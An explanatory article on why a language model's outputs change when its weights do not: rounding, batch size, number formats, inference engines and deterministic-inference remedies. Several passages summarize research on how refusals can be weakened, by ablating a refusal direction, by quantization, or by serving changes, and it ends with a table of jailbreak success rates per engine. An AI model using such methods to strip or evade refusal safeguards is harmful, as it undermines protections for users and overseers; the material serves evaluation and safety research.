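# Why a Language Model's Behavior Changes When Its Weights Do Not

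## What determines a model's output besides its weights

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its weights are numbers, about eight billion of them in an "8B" model, that training adjusts until the program predicts text well and that then stay fixed. The model's output also depends on its serving configuration: the number format that holds the weights, the software and chips that compute with them, the rule for picking each word, and the text that surrounds the user's request. Two companies can download the same weights and get different answers to the same question, and a single server can give different answers an hour apart.

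Often only the wording of the output differs. Sometimes the model gives a wrong answer instead of a right one, or complies with a request it would otherwise have refused. Such compliance matters for safety because developers often test a model in a different configuration from the one people use.

### From request to reply

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chat assistant about overdraft fees. The bank's software puts a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) before the question and may add a page retrieved from the fee schedule. A chat template then joins these pieces into the single string that the model receives, with control markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* stresses that a chat model still only continues a sequence, and that the markers convey the structure of the conversation. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B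 descend from the same base model but use different markers, and the guide warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. If the software omits the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue writing the customer's message.

A tokenizer next cuts the string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes the two phases that follow. In prefill, the model processes the whole input and produces the first output token. In decode, it generates one token at a time and adds each one to the input for the next step, until it produces a special token that ends the reply.

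At each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If there were only two tokens, with logits of 2.0 and 1.9, their probabilities would be 52.5% and 47.5%. Greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, always picks the token with the highest logit. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities.

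Each layer of the model also computes two vectors per token, a key and a value, through which later tokens draw on earlier ones. The server keeps these in a key-value (KV) cache so as not to recompute them at every step. *Stream2LLM* (2026) gives the memory that one sequence needs:

M = 2 · L · ℓ · d · (h_kv / h) · b

The key-value cache occupies 2 × L × ℓ × d × (h_kv / h) × b bytes, where L is the number of layers, ℓ the number of tokens, d the length of the model's internal vectors, h_kv / h the ratio of key-value heads to attention heads, and b the bytes per stored number. The 2 accounts for storing both keys and values. In a model with 32 layers, vectors of length 4,096, one key-value head for every four attention heads, and two bytes per number, a conversation of 8,000 tokens occupies about 1 GB. Thirty-two such conversations occupy more than 33 GB, which is why operators want to compress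 the cache.

An inference engine is the software that loads a model's weights and generates text. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, counted 200 engines in January 2026, among them vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. The arithmetic happens in kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor (GPU). Processing requests in groups, called batches, can produce much more text per second. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the open model Qwen3-8B on one GPU and got 24 tokens per second when the engine processed requests one at a time and 654 when it processed them in batches of 32.

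### Number formats

A computer stores most of these numbers in floating point, which uses one bit for the sign, some bits for an exponent that sets the scale, and the rest for a mantissa that holds the digits. Fewer mantissa bits mean wider gaps between the numbers the format can represent.

| Format | Sign / exponent / mantissa bits | Gap just above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | 0.00000012 |
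| FP16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 / 4 / 3 | 0.125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 / 5 / 2 | 0.25 |
| INT4 | 1 sign bit, 3 magnitude bits | set by a separate scale |

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the loss of precision with the number 1.00012. FP32 stores it with an error of about 0.00000004, while FP16 and BF16 both round it to 1. BF16 keeps the range of FP32 but stores fewer digits. According to *ZipServ* (2026), this trade-off has made BF16 the de facto standard for running language models. *NestedFP* (2025) instead describes FP16 as the standard, with FP8 increasingly used where memory is limited or speed matters.

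INT4 values are evenly spaced and have no exponent. Four bits alone cannot cover the range of a model's weights, so the usual practice is to store one shared scale for each block of 16 to 128 numbers, as *Heterogeneity-Aware Microscaling for Efficient Low-Bit LLM Inference* (2026) describes. Converting a model to a format with fewer bits is called quantization, and it rounds every number it converts.

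### Three groups of causes

The number format, the kernels, the type and number of GPUs, the other requests in the batch and any compression of the weights or cache all affect rounding, in part because floating-point addition gives slightly different sums in different orders. These differences change the logits slightly. Usually the same token still ranks first and the output stays the same, but when two tokens are nearly tied, their order can switch. Yuan and colleagues show this in two greedy runs on one question in BF16. In one run the model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other it assigned "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote a different word. Every later token depends on that word, and Pape and colleagues point out that a single early change can lead to a completely different output.

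Sampling settings change how the server picks a token from the logits, but not the logits themselves. They include the temperature, cut-offs that exclude unlikely tokens, and the seed of the random-number generator. They also include the limit on the reply's length, which determines when the server stops picking tokens.

The system prompt, chat template, conversation history and retrieved documents all affect the model's input text. Changing any of them can change the output even when the top candidate tokens are not nearly tied. A new sentence in the system prompt can change every logit substantially, even on a server whose arithmetic is perfectly reproducible.

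To replay one output exactly, Verma would record a long list of conditions, including the tokenizer revision, the exact bytes of the chat template, the driver version, the state of the cache, the order of earlier requests and the other requests in the same batch. Even if every condition matches, the text may still differ, because some operations may not repeat exactly.

Quantization is the borderline case because it changes the stored values of the weights. It counts as part of the configuration because it doesn't require further training and operators commonly offer the result as the same model in a smaller file. A provider that serves a different model under an old name has replaced the weights entirely, which is a separate problem.

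Some causes are deliberate and others are not. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) treat the answers that quantization changes as a tradeoff for saving memory, and ask how large that tradeoff is. If a server answers differently after a restart with identical settings, they call the change a defect to fix, because nobody chose it or benefited from it. They count the two kinds of change separately.

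### Measuring a change

A change in output can mean several things, and studies that report very different percentages are often measuring different ones. Text divergence is the share of prompts for which two configurations generate text that differs at all. An outcome flip is a change in the judged result for one prompt, for example from right to wrong or from refusal to compliance. Net change is the difference in average score between the configurations. In the following invented example, one model answers ten questions in configurations A and B.

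| Questions | Text in A and B | Result in A | Result in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | identical | right | right |
| 5–7 | different | right | right |
| 8 | different | right | wrong |
| 9 | different | wrong | right |
| 10 | different | wrong | wrong |

The model scores eight out of ten both times, although text divergence is 60% and two of the ten outcomes flipped, one from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. *HiFA4* (2026), a paper on 4-bit attention, expresses the change in accuracy as the number of answers helped minus the number hurt, divided by the number of questions.

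In real measurements, as in the invented ones, accuracy barely changes while individual answers change in both directions. Verma had Qwen3-8B answer five sets of 200 grade-school mathematics problems, first without and then with prefix caching, which reuses stored KV vectors when requests share an opening. With caching on, the text changed on 47% of problems and accuracy fell by 0.10 points, well within the variation between sets. About 1.4% of answers went from wrong to right, and 1.5% went from right to wrong. Blagojevich and Sunderland tested a 4-bit version of Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model from Cloudflare that picks one option from a fixed list. Over 31,275 questions, it got only six fewer right than the original because 436 answers got worse and 430 got better.

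Compressing a model can change about as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong, even though each question has several wrong options and only one right one. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), which introduced "flips" as a measure for compressed models, attributes this balance to confidence. On a multiple-choice exam, the average gap in probability between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's first and second choices was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Because the gap is smaller for wrong answers, a small disturbance changes more of them. One 4-bit method changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and 5.0% of the right ones. Across six quantization methods and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within two points of the original while as many as 13.6% of answers flipped.

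Definitions of a flip vary. Dutta and colleagues leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. Counting these changes would raise their multiple-choice flip counts by 20 to 40%. Blagojevich and Sunderland include them in their flip rates because any changed decision matters to an operator.

Changes that cancel out in an average are more troubling for safety than for exam questions. If a model starts complying with one harmful request and starts refusing another, its refusal rate (the share of harmful requests it declines) stays the same, but someone can now get an answer that the model refused to give under the original configuration.

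### What refusal training produces

A base model, which has completed only the first stage of training, will continue a harmful request much as it continues any other text. Developers then train it on harmful requests paired with refusals and reward the responses they prefer. This changes the probabilities of the model's responses, but it does not add a separate mechanism to the weights that inspects requests and blocks them. The model writes a refusal token by token, like any other reply, so anything that can change its tokens can in principle change its refusals.

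Refusals may be especially easy to disturb because they depend heavily on a reply's opening words, as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) suggests. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was given 330 harmful instructions, 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A token-by-token comparison of safety-trained models with their base versions found that the differences were concentrated in the first few positions. Base models also produced much less harmful output when their replies had to start with a refusal. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful output for 68.6% of the instructions, but for only 2.1% when its reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot".

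*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why safety training mostly affects the start of a reply. Training has the largest effect on tokens that the model does not yet predict. Once a reply has begun "I cannot", a base model already predicts the rest of a refusal, so the later tokens contribute little to training. The paper's proof assumes that the model is nearly certain of those later tokens. The measured probabilities rise sharply after the opening but settle nearer one half, so the mechanism is plausible in a weaker form than the theorem states.

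Later work on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, partly supports the idea of an early commitment. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal state of four such models at the first token of their thinking. It separated eventual refusals from eventual compliance with a score of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the first fifth of the thinking, the outcome rarely changed. The first token itself was a much weaker predictor, so the commitment lies more in the model's internal state than in any particular word.

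Other results limit the claim that safety training is shallow. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models retain an internal signal of harmfulness deep into a reply, even where their behavior does not reflect it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but its own method moves the change made by training to an assessment that the model writes before deciding. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and finds that they differ from the base model throughout the response. Shallowness therefore seems to result from common training recipes, which a developer can change.

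A model's output also depends on its activations, the vectors it computes on the way to its logits. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction in activation space that controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones.

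A single direction is too simple an account of refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that whole families of directions can control refusal, and that Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of prompts that call for different kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime or declining a task beyond the model's abilities. The directions for these kinds of refusal were clearly different, but strengthening any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

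If refusal depends on a few tokens and a few directions in the model's activations, a small numerical disturbance might break it, but only on requests where the model is already about as likely to comply as to refuse. A refusal that starts with 99% probability will survive ordinary rounding. A direct test also gives the theory mixed support. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) found that a 4-bit version of the small model Llama 3.2 1B had a refusal rate on harmful requests 68 percentage points lower than the original's. Yet in every quantized version probed, the refusal direction was almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.97 (1 means identical). The results for opening tokens fit the theory better, since models that lost refusals also tended to lose their stock opening phrases. But the change in the model's uncertainty at the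 first token did not distinguish the versions that refused far less despite good quality scores from the versions that quantization had not made less safe.

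## Rounding, batch size and why temperature zero is not deterministic

On most servers, the same prompt can produce different replies even with greedy decoding, which removes the random draw from text generation. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. The order a server uses depends on how many requests it is handling.

### Why the order of addition matters

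In ordinary arithmetic (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). In floating point the two can differ. BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, seven stored and one implied, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for such ties rounds it down to 256. The result then depends on which numbers meet first:

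(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Extra digits shrink the discrepancy but do not remove it. Yuan and colleagues show that even in FP32, adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in different orders changes the final bits of the result. Horace He, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all very close to the true sum of zero. A language model performs sums like these, often with thousands of terms, in every layer.

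Suppose two candidate tokens have exact logits of 10.00 and 9.97. Between 8 and 16, neighboring BF16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, and the one nearest to 9.97 is 10.0, so both logits round to 10.0 and tie. SGLang's sampler then picks whichever tied token comes first in its list, according to *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026). A difference of 0.01 in one sum can change which token it picks. If a different order of addition had made the lower logit 9.96, that logit would have rounded to 9.9375, and the sampler would have picked the token with the higher logit regardless of list order.

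Every later token is conditioned on that word. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then again on a server receiving six requests per second. The two replies to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no matching tokens before the next mismatch. This comparison exaggerates the drift in meaning, because one extra word shifts all the later tokens out of alignment, but it shows that texts rarely match again once they differ.

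### Why the order changes

An older explanation attributes the nondeterminism to parallel hardware. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and if each adds its contribution to a total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition is unpredictable. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, saying that thread scheduling determines the order.

He argues that this is mostly wrong for language models. The forward pass, the computation from input tokens to logits, typically contains no atomic adds, the GPU operations that accumulate results in whatever order the threads finish. He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time, even though the GPU used floating point and ran many threads in parallel.

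What changes from one request to the next is the size of the batch. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a kernel that adds four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a chip with two processors. If the batch contains only this row of numbers, the kernel splits it so that neither processor sits idle, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four rows, there is enough work to give each processor whole rows, and the kernel adds a + b + c + d from left to right. With the values 256, 0, 1 and 1 in BF16, the split version gives 258 and the left-to-right version gives 256. (Many real kernels keep running totals in FP32, so their discrepancies are much smaller.)

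A kernel is batch-invariant if it returns the same bits for a request whatever else is in the batch. Most fast kernels for matrix multiplication are not. In one of He's tests, multiplying a single row by a matrix gave results that differed by up to 1,669 from those for the same row multiplied as part of a batch of 2,048. The inputs were large numbers of both signs that mostly cancel, which makes the effect look far larger than it is in a working model.

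A server can therefore be deterministic while its users see random variation. Given the same set of requests, it would return exactly the same replies. But each user controls only their own request, and the others depend on how busy the server is. That load determines the batch size, which determines the rounding. He notes that this happens on CPUs and Google's TPU chips as well as on GPUs.

### How far replies move

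Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model, at temperature zero. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies had "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight had "New York City", both of which are correct. When the lab used batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

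This test used one prompt and did not score the answers. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined a model's answers to 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. Changing only the load on a standard SGLang server changed 33 of the answers, or 2.5%.

The effect can be much larger when a model reasons at length. Yuan and colleagues ran four open models with greedy decoding in twelve configurations: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives results for the least stable model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on 30 competition mathematics problems (AIME'24) and on hard programming problems (LiveCodeBench-Hard). Text divergence here means that at least one of the twelve replies differed from the others.

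| Measure | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24: standard deviation of accuracy, in points | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| AIME'24: standard deviation of reply length, in tokens | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| AIME'24: text divergence | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| LiveCodeBench-Hard: standard deviation of accuracy, in points | 1.19 | 1.98 | 0.42 |
| LiveCodeBench-Hard: standard deviation of reply length, in tokens | 8,036 | 7,477 | 646 |
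| LiveCodeBench-Hard: text divergence | 100% | 100% | 24% |

The 9.15 points amount to fewer than three problems, because the test has only 30. On a 500-problem mathematics test, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points in BF16. Still, people compare models by single runs on AIME, and a gap of a few points between two models could come entirely from the machines that ran them.

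The changes in length are harder to dismiss. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write out long reasoning, the standard deviation of reply length on AIME was 211 tokens, compared with 9,190 for the reasoning model. Part of the reason is that longer replies have more chances to diverge. If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing, about 90% of replies would be unchanged after 100 tokens, 37% after 1,000 and almost none after 10,000. In practice the chance varies from token to token, and Yuan and colleagues also found that the top two candidates were often nearly tied in the reasoning models.

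### Which tokens are at risk

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured probabilities instead of text. They put test questions into batches with other randomly chosen questions, repeated this 50 times, and recorded how much the probability of each candidate token changed. They compared runs only up to the point where one of them diverged, so that every token had the same text before it.

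The logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, but the probabilities did not. Near 0 or 1 they hardly moved, while between about 0.1 and 0.9 they moved noticeably. The softmax function explains the difference. With only two candidate tokens, whose logits are z₁ and z₂, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂))

and a small change in its logit changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much. Raising the logit by 0.1 takes a probability of 50% to 52.5%, but a probability of 99% only to 99.1%.

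Most tokens are safe for this reason, since often only one continuation is plausible, as when the model is halfway through a word. About 90% of the probabilities that Fu and colleagues recorded varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The pattern was much the same across four models, four kinds of accelerator and sizes from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. If that holds more widely, some models are less stable than others mainly because their replies are longer or contain more uncertain tokens, not because their arithmetic is noisier. An evaluator could then estimate how unstable a model is from the token probabilities of a single run. Because only uncertain tokens are at risk, a change of batch should affect only evenly balanced refusals, and researchers have tested this prediction directly.

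The two probability studies found opposite effects of batch size. Yuan and colleagues found slightly more variation with smaller batches, and Fu and colleagues found more with larger ones. But they measured slightly different things. At each batch size, Yuan's group compared different types and numbers of GPUs, while Fu's group used one GPU and changed the other questions in the batch. Neither result supports a general rule that large or small batches are safer.

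### Mixture-of-experts models

The models described so far, except for Qwen3-235B-A22B, are dense, meaning that every token passes through all the weights in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model instead has layers with many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores process the token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, the router scores 128 experts.

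In a mixture-of-experts model, rounding can also affect the output by changing which experts process a token. Suppose the router uses the two highest-scoring experts, and the second and third have scores of 0.2001 and 0.2000. A rounding difference of 0.0002 can swap them, and the token then passes through different weights. A small error can therefore become a larger one partway through the computation, whereas in a dense model it usually stays small until it reaches the choice of a token. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) warns that, near a routing tie, an engine that uses floating point may select different experts from one run or machine to the next.

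Near-ties in routing may be common. *MoE Pretraining* (2026), a study of how dividing work across devices affects training, found that 2.7% of early routing decisions were nearly tied in a model with 8 experts and 23.3% in a model of the same size with 64. But outputs were no less stable in the models with more experts. Many of the small experts seemed to be interchangeable, so a token sent to a different one got a similar result. The study looked at models in training, not on a server, but it gives reason to doubt that every change of expert matters.

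There is little direct evidence from servers. Verma gave models one fixed prompt in five settings: alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests. In the original run, the dense Qwen3-8B produced two different replies and Qwen3-30B-A3B produced four. That contrast did not reproduce over five repeats of the whole test, where the counts were one and two.

| Model | Type | Different replies across the five settings |
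|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | dense | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | dense | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | mixture of experts | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | mixture of experts | 3.8 on average |

Only gpt-oss-20b showed extra variation, as the mixture-of-experts Qwen model did no worse than the dense Qwen3-14B. The models also differ in size, family and the code that runs them, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of routing. Rerouting is a plausible cause of the extra variation in gpt-oss-20b, but the test could not detect it because Verma did not log which experts the routers selected or how close the experts' scores were.

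### Remedies

The simplest remedy is higher precision. The FP32 results show that smaller rounding errors change which token ranks first far less often, but FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before each multiplication. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of replies diverged. The arithmetic still runs in FP32, so LayerCast mainly saves memory. Neither method guarantees identical output, because rounding can still change which token ranks first when the top scores are close enough.

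Batch-invariant kernels do give a guarantee. They still round, but they always add in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab had to repair three operations, the ones in which a model sums over many numbers:

- **RMSNorm** rescales each token's vector by the typical size of its entries. The repaired kernel always gives the whole vector to one processor core, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle.
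- **Matrix multiplication** normally uses different kernels for different shapes, and for small batches it may split each sum across several cores. The repair uses one kernel configuration for every shape.
- **Attention** sums over all the earlier tokens in the conversation. With 1,000 of them in the cache, a standard kernel might make four pieces of 250 when the batch is small and fewer, larger pieces when it is big. The repaired kernel fixes the size of a piece instead of the number, giving three pieces of 256 and one of 232 regardless of the batch.

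Attention also has to give the same result however the engine divides up a request. Suppose the kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and 80 tokens are already in the cache when 48 new ones arrive. Processing the two groups separately takes three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, but processing all 128 together takes four, which changes the order of addition. The fix is to put the new keys and values into the cache before computing attention, so that the layout is always the same.

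Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they cannot adapt to the batch. In He's test, Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short replies on standard vLLM, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. Within weeks, SGLang had its own deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%. In 50 trials, ordinary SGLang gave as many as 18 different outputs to one prompt, while the deterministic mode always gave only one. The deterministic mode did not yet support mixture-of-experts models.

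The slowdown can be far greater on larger models. Xin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang with Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four GPUs, and measured 1.67 to 10.3 times the usual time per output token. They attribute this to these modes using only one conservative kernel for each operation. Many fast kernels are batch-invariant on their own, but the engine switches between them according to the batch, and two kernels can round the same sum differently. Their system, Detent, finds the few settings through which the batch affects kernel choice and fixes them in advance. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times the usual time per output token, but it needs tuning for each workload to be that fast.

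Another approach leaves the kernels alone and keeps the shape of the batch constant. Most kernels add in the same order whenever the batch has the same shape, regardless of a request's position in it. Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, processes each prompt by itself and then fills every decoding batch up to a fixed size with dummy entries. One decoding step with 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds on the standard engine, 32.6 with CoRun and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels. *BlockLock* (2026), which also fixes the shape of the batch, reports 5.4 to 6.9% more latency than standard vLLM on two Qwen3 models in batches of four. In the same setting, vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled the latency.

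LLM-42 takes its idea from speculative decoding, a technique in which a fast process drafts several tokens and a more reliable one checks them together. In LLM-42 the same model does both jobs:

1. The engine processes the prompt without mixing it arbitrarily with others, which makes the first output token repeatable.
2. It generates the next few dozen tokens in ordinary batches, at full speed.
3. It recomputes those tokens in a single pass that always has the same shape, and therefore always rounds in the same way.
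4. It keeps the draft up to the first mismatch, substitutes the token from the checking pass there, discards the rest of the draft and continues.

The engine also replaces the draft's entries in the key-value cache with those from the checking pass. Otherwise, small differences in the cache could change later tokens even when all earlier tokens matched. Each check yields at least one new token, so the process cannot get stuck.

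Checking adds little work because mismatches are rare. When all 4,096 requests in a test needed repeatable output, Gond and colleagues found that the engine had to recompute 11% of tokens in the worst of eight workloads and under 2.5% in the others. The share was higher, typically above 6%, when requests arrived over time and batch sizes fluctuated. The main advantage is that users can ask for determinism one request at a time. When only one of eleven running requests needed it, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed the whole batch from 931 tokens per second to 415, while LLM-42 ran at 911. In the prototype, each check briefly pauses every request on the server, and requests cannot share cached prefixes. The speed tests covered only Llama-3.1-8B.

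| Remedy | Guarantee | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | None, but most replies match, even across GPU types | About twice the memory and time of BF16 |
| LayerCast | None; under 3.4% of replies diverge | 34% less memory than FP32 |
| Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang | Same output whatever the batch | From 34% slower to 10.3 times the latency |
| Detent | Same output whatever the batch | 1.04 to 1.17 times the latency |
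| CoRun and BlockLock | Same output whatever else is running | 1.7 times the usual decoding step (CoRun); 5 to 7% more latency (BlockLock) |
| LLM-42 | Same output, for the requests that ask for it | Up to 11% of tokens recomputed in offline tests |

The overheads were measured on different models, engines and loads, so they give only a rough ranking. The guarantees of determinism are also limited. Zhao and colleagues state that theirs does not extend to other hardware, kernel versions, number formats or ways of dividing a model among GPUs. No method in the table guarantees identical results when an evaluator repeats a test on a different type of GPU. Higher precision is the one method with published results for that case.

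An easier option for evaluators who need a reliable score, but not identical text, is to sample many replies and average the scores. Yuan and colleagues did this for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME in BF16, using six combinations of batch size and GPU count. The standard deviation of the average scores across the six combinations was 1.7 points with 16 runs each and 0.4 points with 64.

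## Inference engines, attention kernels and prefix caches

A server with batch-invariant kernels gives the same reply to the same request every time, but a different engine running the same weights may give another reply. Engines use different kernels, which round differently. They also process the prompt and the logits differently, often because of default settings that users never see.

### What an engine adds

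Operators use specialized engines because they are fast. Verma got 654 tokens per second from Qwen3-8B with Hugging Face's transformers library, while vLLM reached 13,392 on the same type of GPU. Most of the techniques that make these engines faster can also change the output.

An engine may use CUDA graphs as well as its own kernels. A CUDA graph records a long sequence of GPU operations so that the computer can replay them with one command instead of launching each separately. In one of Verma's tests, running without CUDA graphs cut throughput by 38%. Many engines also offer prefix caching, which avoids recomputing a long system prompt for every request, and speculative decoding, in which a small model usually drafts tokens for the large one to check.

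The engine can also change the model's output in two ways that don't involve rounding. It may adjust the logits before it picks a token, for example by lowering those of tokens that have already appeared (a repetition penalty). It may also add its own marker at the start of the prompt when it turns the prompt into tokens.

### Five engines and one reference

Pape and colleagues compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama with a reference, the transformers library. They ran five open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on an NVIDIA H100 GPU, with FP16 weights, greedy decoding and a batch size of one. They applied the chat templates themselves so every engine received the same string, and averaged the scores over twelve seeds. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school math problems.

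| Engine | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.47% | 84.23% | 90.83% | 91.74% |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% | 84.15% | 90.45% | 91.74% |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% | 84.53% | 90.45% | 91.79% |
| Ollama | 61.87% | 74.30% | 90.75% | 91.81% |
| SGLang | 78.24% | 84.23% | 90.45% | 91.74% |
| vLLM | 78.32% | 83.85% | 90.47% | 91.72% |
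| Highest minus lowest, in points | 16.6 | 10.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The DeepSeek model scored 16.6 points lower on Ollama than on the reference. It gave different answers on the two for 27.37% of the problems, or more than 360, including some it got wrong both times. The spread was about as large on a different GPU, the L40 (17.2 points), and with sampling at a temperature of 0.7 (16.3 points).

Even so, the five models ranked in the same order as on the reference in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception was LMDeploy on GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, where the DeepSeek model beat Qwen3 4B by half a point. On the reference, it had trailed by two and a half points. The choice of engine is therefore most likely to change the ranking when two models have close scores.

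### Hidden defaults and numerical drift

Rounding probably doesn't explain the 16-point gap between Ollama and llama.cpp, because both loaded the weights from the same FP16 file format and add up matrix products in FP32. Pape and colleagues traced most of Ollama's losses to two default settings.

Ollama put a beginning-of-sequence token in front of prompts the team had already formatted, even in its "raw" mode. Removing the token raised accuracy on GSM8K by 7.35 points for the DeepSeek model and 8.34 for Llama.

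Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1. The usual form of this penalty divides a positive logit by 1.1 if the token has appeared recently, so a digit with a logit of 20.0 drops to 18.2, below another digit at 19.0. Worked solutions in mathematics repeat the same numbers many times, so the penalty can make a model write a wrong digit. Turning it off added 11.67 points for the DeepSeek model and 1.67 for Llama. The team tested each correction separately, and the DeepSeek model's two gains add up to more than its whole gap to the reference, so the effects of the two corrections probably overlap.

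LMDeploy added the same kind of token for the DeepSeek model. Removing it raised the model's score from 73.54% to 78.24%, the same as on llama.cpp and SGLang. The token problem didn't affect Qwen3 4B, whose template doesn't use a beginning-of-sequence token, and the penalty made no net difference to its score.

The remaining differences come from numerical drift. They are small on GSM8K, where the three engines with neither default scored within 0.23 points of the reference for the DeepSeek model. The percentage gap is larger on GPQA, with Qwen3 4B scoring 34.81% on vLLM and 38.89% on llama.cpp, but it amounts to only about eight questions.

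Pape and colleagues switched off the likely sources of drift one at a time. Without prefix caching, the DeepSeek model's GPQA score rose by 3.54 points on Ollama and fell by 0.51 on llama.cpp. CUDA graphs changed GPQA scores by up to 1.52 points in either direction. Scores also depended on how an engine breaks ties between tokens with identical logits. The reference always takes the token with the lower vocabulary number, while LMDeploy's parallel kernel picks one arbitrarily. Making LMDeploy follow the reference's rule lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.54 points, or seven questions, and hardly changed its GSM8K score. No single optimization consistently raised or lowered scores. The team also compared the models' internal vectors after every layer and found that small differences built up until the top token changed, with no single layer responsible.

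Readers of published evaluations often cannot check for such effects. Of 2,257 recent conference papers that ran open models locally and released no code, only 36% named the inference engine.

### The jailbreak test

In the same study, Pape and colleagues tested the safety of two of the models by measuring how often adversarial prompts from JailbreakBench elicited harmful output.

| Engine | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
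|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 2.0% | 48.9% |
| llama.cpp | 2.0% | 48.2% |
| LMDeploy | 2.0% | 47.3% |
| Ollama | 2.0% | 42.9% |
| SGLang | 2.0% | 47.1% |
| vLLM | 2.0% | 51.8% |

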